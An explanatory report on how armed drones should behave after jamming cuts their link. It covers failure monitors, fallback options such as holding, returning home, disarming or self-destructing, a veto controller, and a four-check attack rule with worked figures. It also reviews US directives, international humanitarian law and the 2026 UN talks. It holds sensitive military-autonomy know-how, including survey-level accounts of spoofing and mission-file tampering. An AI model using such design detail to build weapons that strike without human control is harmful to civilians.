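The runway experiment suggests that shared training data are not always the main problem. The second and third monitors learned from the same training images. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise, the network made errors on 82 images in 100. The third monitor used the network's own internal numbers, which the noise had distorted, and caught 5 of those errors. The second looked only at the image and could measure the noise directly. It caught all 82 errors, but it did so by rejecting every image, including the 18 that the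 network had handled correctly.

Developers can estimate how often two detectors fail together by running both on the same test images. If each fails on 2% of the images and both fail on 1%, the second detector misses half of the first one's failures. If their failures were independent, it would miss only 2% of them. The test labels have to come from people who didn't label the training data.

### What researchers have studied and what they have neglected

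Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh screened 2,935 studies, kept 1,899, and used their titles to sort them by communication channel and stage of use. Radio links account for 76% of the roughly 1,200 entries in the channel count, and satellite links for 20%. Wired connections account for only 2%, although crews often load mission files through them. The title of a paper on altered routes may not mention a cable, but the imbalance is too large for such omissions to explain all of it.

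Defences are also uneven. The survey lists four kinds of defence against radio jamming, and ways to recover afterwards. It lists three against satellite spoofing and two against attacks that fool recognition models, with no established way to recover from either. Field tests are rare even in the popular areas. Radio links have 5 field tests and 15 simulations, and satellite links have 2 field tests and 8 simulations.

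The survey identifies the integrity of mission plans as a gap. Public guidance rarely sets out a complete, checkable process for signing and verifying mission files and for handling them after the flight. The survey isn't entirely consistent about existing measures. One table shows no notable detection measures before launch, but the text describes tools that compare a mission file's hash with that of an approved version.

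Better datasets would also help. Research on satellite spoofing depends heavily on two public datasets, TEXBAT and OAKBAT, so a detector may do well on them and poorly elsewhere. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found few datasets that link communications records with the vehicle's mode changes and the mission's outcome. Without such datasets, researchers can measure whether an alarm sounded but not whether it would have prevented a wrong strike.

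The survey also covers only attacks, not honest mistakes such as outdated coordinates, and it excludes classified military work.

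## What the aircraft may do after contact is lost

A drone that abstains from attacking is still in the air with an explosive charge, and its software still has to direct it. Nobody can send it instructions once the link is lost, so developers and commanders have to choose what it will do before launch. Almost every option relies on some of the same onboard data that may have caused the problem.

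The drone also needs a way to detect lost contact, because a pilot who is content with the course may send no commands for a while. One simple solution is for the ground station to send a short "still here" message every second. Suppose interference destroys 20% of these messages at random. A drone that declares the link lost after three missing messages in a row will do so falsely about four times in a ten-minute flight. If it waits for ten, the chance of even one false declaration falls to about 1 in 20,000, but at 100 km/h the drone covers almost 280 m in those ten seconds. Real interference comes in bursts, so the drone would probably have to wait even longer.

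### Seven possible behaviours

| Behaviour | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the marked target | The pilot's mark and the tracker's latest picture | The lock jumps to another object, or civilians arrive |
| Hold, circling until the link returns | Position, height, remaining battery | Wind carries the circle away, or the battery runs out over a village |
| Return to the launch site | Position, home coordinates, terrain heights | The stored home is out of date, or friendly troops shoot at the drone |
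| Divert to a safe place | Position and a list of empty sites | People have moved onto the site |
| Disarm | A clock or another trigger, and the true state of the fuze | The explosive is still there when the drone comes down |
| Self-destruct | A trigger, and some knowledge of what lies below | Fragments fall on people |
| Search a permitted area for targets | Position, boundaries, target descriptions, trained model, protected sites, clock | Any of these is wrong |

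Continuing to a marked target needs the least stored data, which is a good reason to allow it more readily than a search. Holding is risky without an accurate position. If the drone can't measure a 5 m/s wind, it will drift 6 km while circling for 20 minutes.

Returning home often solves the problem, because the link and satellite signals tend to come back as the drone leaves the jammer behind. Until then, the navigation error keeps growing. The faulty accelerometer described earlier, which put a drone 1.8 km off after ten minutes, would put it nearly 6 km off after 20. The stored home position must also be correct. If the crew has moved and the file still holds the old launch site, an armed drone will arrive where nobody expects it.

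Unlike most safeguards, disarming on a timer doesn't depend on the drone's position. The armed Ukrainian drones that came down in Finland had strayed far from their routes, so a rule such as "disarm outside the target area" would have relied on a position estimate that had probably failed. A rule such as "disarm four hours after launch" would have worked wherever they were. They would still have been unsafe to touch, because a disarmed warhead still contains its explosive. Self-destruction removes that danger but can harm people below, so it suits a small interceptor over open country much better than a large strike drone over a city.

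An aircraft that searches for a target after losing contact needs nearly everything in the mission file. Under the American definition, searching also changes it from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one when the link fails.

These behaviours can follow one another. A drone might hold for two minutes, head for home if contact has not returned, and disarm when its time limit expires. The appropriate behaviour also depends on the stage of the flight. A drone can easily turn back before the pilot has marked a target, but it may be unable to do so two seconds before impact.

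### A separate controller with a veto

Nobody can test a large neural network on every image it might receive. Engineers in aviation and robotics partly address this with run-time assurance. The complicated software controls normal flight while a much smaller program, the monitor, checks a few simple conditions. If any condition isn't met, the monitor switches control to a simple backup routine, such as climbing away and disarming.

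The monitor is useful because it is small enough to test thoroughly. If it depends on four yes-or-no conditions, it has 16 possible combinations of inputs, and testers can try every one. A real monitor also handles distances and speeds, which makes it harder to test, but it is still far easier to test than the network. The monitor should run on its own processor with its own signed copy of the limits, so that a fault in the main software can't disable it. It should be able to stop an attack but never start one.

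A monitor has to act before the drone breaks a limit, since the aircraft takes time to respond. The distance it must leave to a boundary is roughly

d = vτ + e

where v is the speed, τ is the time needed to turn away and e is an allowance for position error. At 40 m/s, with three seconds to turn and a 100 m allowance, d is 220 m. Inside a permitted area 1 km square, that leaves a square 560 m wide, or 31% of the area. If a long stretch without map fixes raises the allowance to 400 m, the margin becomes 520 m on each side and no usable area remains. The monitor would then veto every attack, which is the right result for a drone that no longer knows where it is.

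The same arithmetic gives the latest point at which a veto can work. A drone that needs three seconds to turn away at 40 m/s can't avoid anything less than 120 m ahead.

Even a perfectly reliable monitor would have allowed the attack on the dairy if it had used the same false position. So the monitor needs independent data, such as a second position source, as well as its own processor.

### Limits on area, time, target type and data age

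An area limit in a mission file is only as reliable as the drone's position estimate, and a limit on target type is only as reliable as its recognition model. A time limit needs only a clock, so commanders who expect heavy jamming have good reason to rely more on short time limits than on tightly drawn boundaries.

Age limits are less familiar. They need a record of when somebody last observed each fact, not just the date on the file. The exponential ageing model gives the longest acceptable age as

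t = −T ln p

where T is the mean time before the fact changes, p is the required chance that it is still true, and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 90%, a vehicle that stays put for 30 minutes on average gets an age limit of about three minutes. A building that keeps its use for ten years on average gets about a year. A single expiry date for the whole file would be far too loose for the vehicle or absurdly strict for the building, so each entry needs its own.

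### A rule with four checks

Suppose a drone that has lost its link may attack only if it passes four checks.

1. Selection: an operator marked this target before the link failed, and the tracker has followed it without a break.
2. Position: the drone is inside the permitted area and far enough from protected sites, with allowance for error.
3. Recognition: a detector that did not take part in the tracking agrees that the object is of the permitted type.
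4. Data age: every entry the attack relies on is within its age limit.

If any check fails, the drone turns away and follows its backup routine.

Suppose 1,000 missions lose their links, with 900 heading for the right target and 100 for a wrong one. Suppose also that the checks fail independently, and that an attack on the right target passes the selection check 97% of the time, the position check 90%, the recognition check 85% and the age check 80%. Applied in that order, the checks stop 27, 87, 118 and 134 of the 900 attacks, leaving 534. If attacks on wrong targets pass the same checks 60%, 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, 6 of the 100 get through.

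If several checks rely on the same bad map or label, 30 wrong attacks might get through instead of 6, as the third column below shows.

| | No checks | Four independent checks | Checks with shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right targets attacked | 900 | 534 | 534 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 100 | 6 | 30 |
| Good missions abandoned | 0 | 366 | 366 |
| Wrong targets as a share of attacks | 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

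Under this rule, drones abandon about four good missions for each wrong strike prevented, or about five if the checks share faults. These rates are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse. CSIS puts the success rate for guided strikes at about 75%. If the rule cut that rate by the same proportion, it would fall to about 44%, which is still more than twice the rate without the software.

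The age limit on "no civilians here" should stay even when a tracker has an unbroken view of a lorry. The tracker has fresher information about the lorry than any file, but it follows only the lorry and doesn't detect people who have walked up beside it. Developers under pressure would probably relax the age check because it is the most restrictive, and they could cite the tracker's fresher information to justify this.

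Abandoning an attack can also lead to deaths. If a drone turns back before destroying a rocket launcher, the launcher may fire on a town an hour later. The US Department of Defense takes this risk into account in its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and explicitly says that this does not mean never engaging. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

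### Could an enemy force every drone to abort?

If drones turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy can protect a target simply by placing a jammer beside it. Ukrainian and Russian engineers built target lock to defeat that defence, so either army is unlikely to accept a rule that restores it. This objection seems right when applied to a blanket order to abort on a lost link.

Jamming is much less effective against the four checks, because none of them depends on a working link. A drone whose pilot has marked a tank, and which still passes every other check, continues its attack despite the jamming. An enemy can still make the checks harder to pass. If jamming satellite navigation lowered the pass rate for position from 90% to 60%, the number of good attacks in the example would fall by a third, from 534 to 356. That would help the defender, but most of the attacks would still go ahead.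 Better map matching would restore some of the lost attacks, and a jammer reveals its location when it transmits.

An enemy could exploit a permissive rule in a different way. If it knows that jammed drones continue with whatever position data they have, it could try to use their errors to direct them towards civilians or the attacker's own troops, then publicise the result. US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how it balances rapid adoption with preventing manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Strict checks make such manipulation harder but cause more missions to be aborted. A commander has to decide whether the enemy is more likely to exploit a permissive rule or strict checks, and the answer may differ between an empty tree line and a city.

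### The American rule of 2012

The United States once required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". Under the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon in that state was not to select and engage any target, or specific group of targets, that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, it could continue towards a tank the operator had marked but could not look for another one.

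The same directive allowed exceptions to the rule if three senior officials approved the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version no longer contains the sentence. On the day of its release, Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive remained unchanged. That is roughly correct for a drone designed to start its own search when jammed. Such a drone has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval unless it falls under one of a few exceptions, mostly for defensive and non-lethal uses. The developer therefore still needs approval from much the same officials as before.

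The omission of the 2012 sentence matters more for drones that are not supposed to search for targets. That sentence required designers to make sure that a weapon out of contact does not pick new targets. The 2023 definition depends on intention, so it still covers a drone whose target lock jumps from a lorry to a van no operator selected. Other parts of the 2023 text still require designers to minimise such failures, and list jamming and spoofing among the causes, but they do not include the explicit instruction about lost links.

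The newer text is stricter in one respect. The 2012 directive required a weapon to finish its attack within the intended time, or else stop or ask an operator. In 2023 the department added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could reasonably include the age of the data. The 2023 directive also requires monitoring for changes in data inputs that could cause failures in autonomous weapons that go through senior review.

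### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), also requires a review every year after that. No update appears to have become public by early December. Unless the department has issued one without publishing it, the 2023 text still applies.

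The memorandum also requires that AI adopted by national security agencies be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading, no drone meets that definition while its links are down. A more workable reading would count corrective action that people arranged beforehand, such as a time limit or a veto controller. The updated directive would be the natural place to specify which reading applies.

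There is also disagreement about how to define autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Adding a sentence on lost links would fit that approach.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine points towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the April revision describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Jamming would cut off that monitoring too. The doctrine also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

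The department is also reorganising its drone forces. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. The deadlines she describes concern commanders, careers and legal authority, so the rules for a drone that has lost its link will have to come from another source.

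### Verifying targets and calling off attacks

The law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it. Two of those precautions are directly relevant to a drone that has lost contact. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

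The duty to verify a target applies mostly before launch, so jamming doesn't excuse a failure to meet it. If planners use a ten-year-old record of a building when newer pictures are available, they have failed in that duty whether or not the link to the weapon works.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply. If a bus stops beside the target and nobody can see it, it is unclear whether anything has "become apparent". On one reading, the law binds people and judges them on what they could reasonably know and do. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and nobody considers all shells unlawful for that reason. On this view, a commander who checked the target carefully and then lost contact through enemy jamming has done nothing wrong.

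The comparison with a shell works well for a drone in its last few seconds but badly for one that flies for eight hours, because a great deal can change in that time. A commander who expects jamming also knows before launch that he will probably be unable to call off the attack. It seems reasonable to ask him to make up for that in advance by choosing a target that doesn't move, setting a short time limit or using a fibre-optic drone where the range allows. People can go further and program some of their reasons for cancelling into a veto controller before the flight. The controller can apply a crude rule such as "turn away if anyone is within 50 m", but it can't assess whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain.

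Governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagree mainly about how much of this to leave to commanders. The American directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it does not require a weapon to stay in contact. The ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make the law itself hard to follow because what they do is hard to predict and limit. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it calls for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

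These positions concern autonomous weapons in general, so applying them to a lost link is partly guesswork. A drone that begins hunting for soldiers when its link fails would fall under the ban the ICRC wants. A drone that goes on to attack a tank already marked for it probably would not, since a person chose the target. The American approach could allow both, if senior officials approved the first drone and its operators used it with enough care.

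### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

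The governments agreed on a two-year process instead. A group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

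The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations, but the proposal failed. Russia's objections over procedure had already led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want drones that work under jamming, was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua.

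The experts' mandate covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An instrument with that scope would probably not cover a drone that only follows the target its pilot marked, but switching on a fallback search would bring the same drone within it. That setting may be a single line in the mission file, and an inspector could not tell from the outside of the aircraft whether the search was on.
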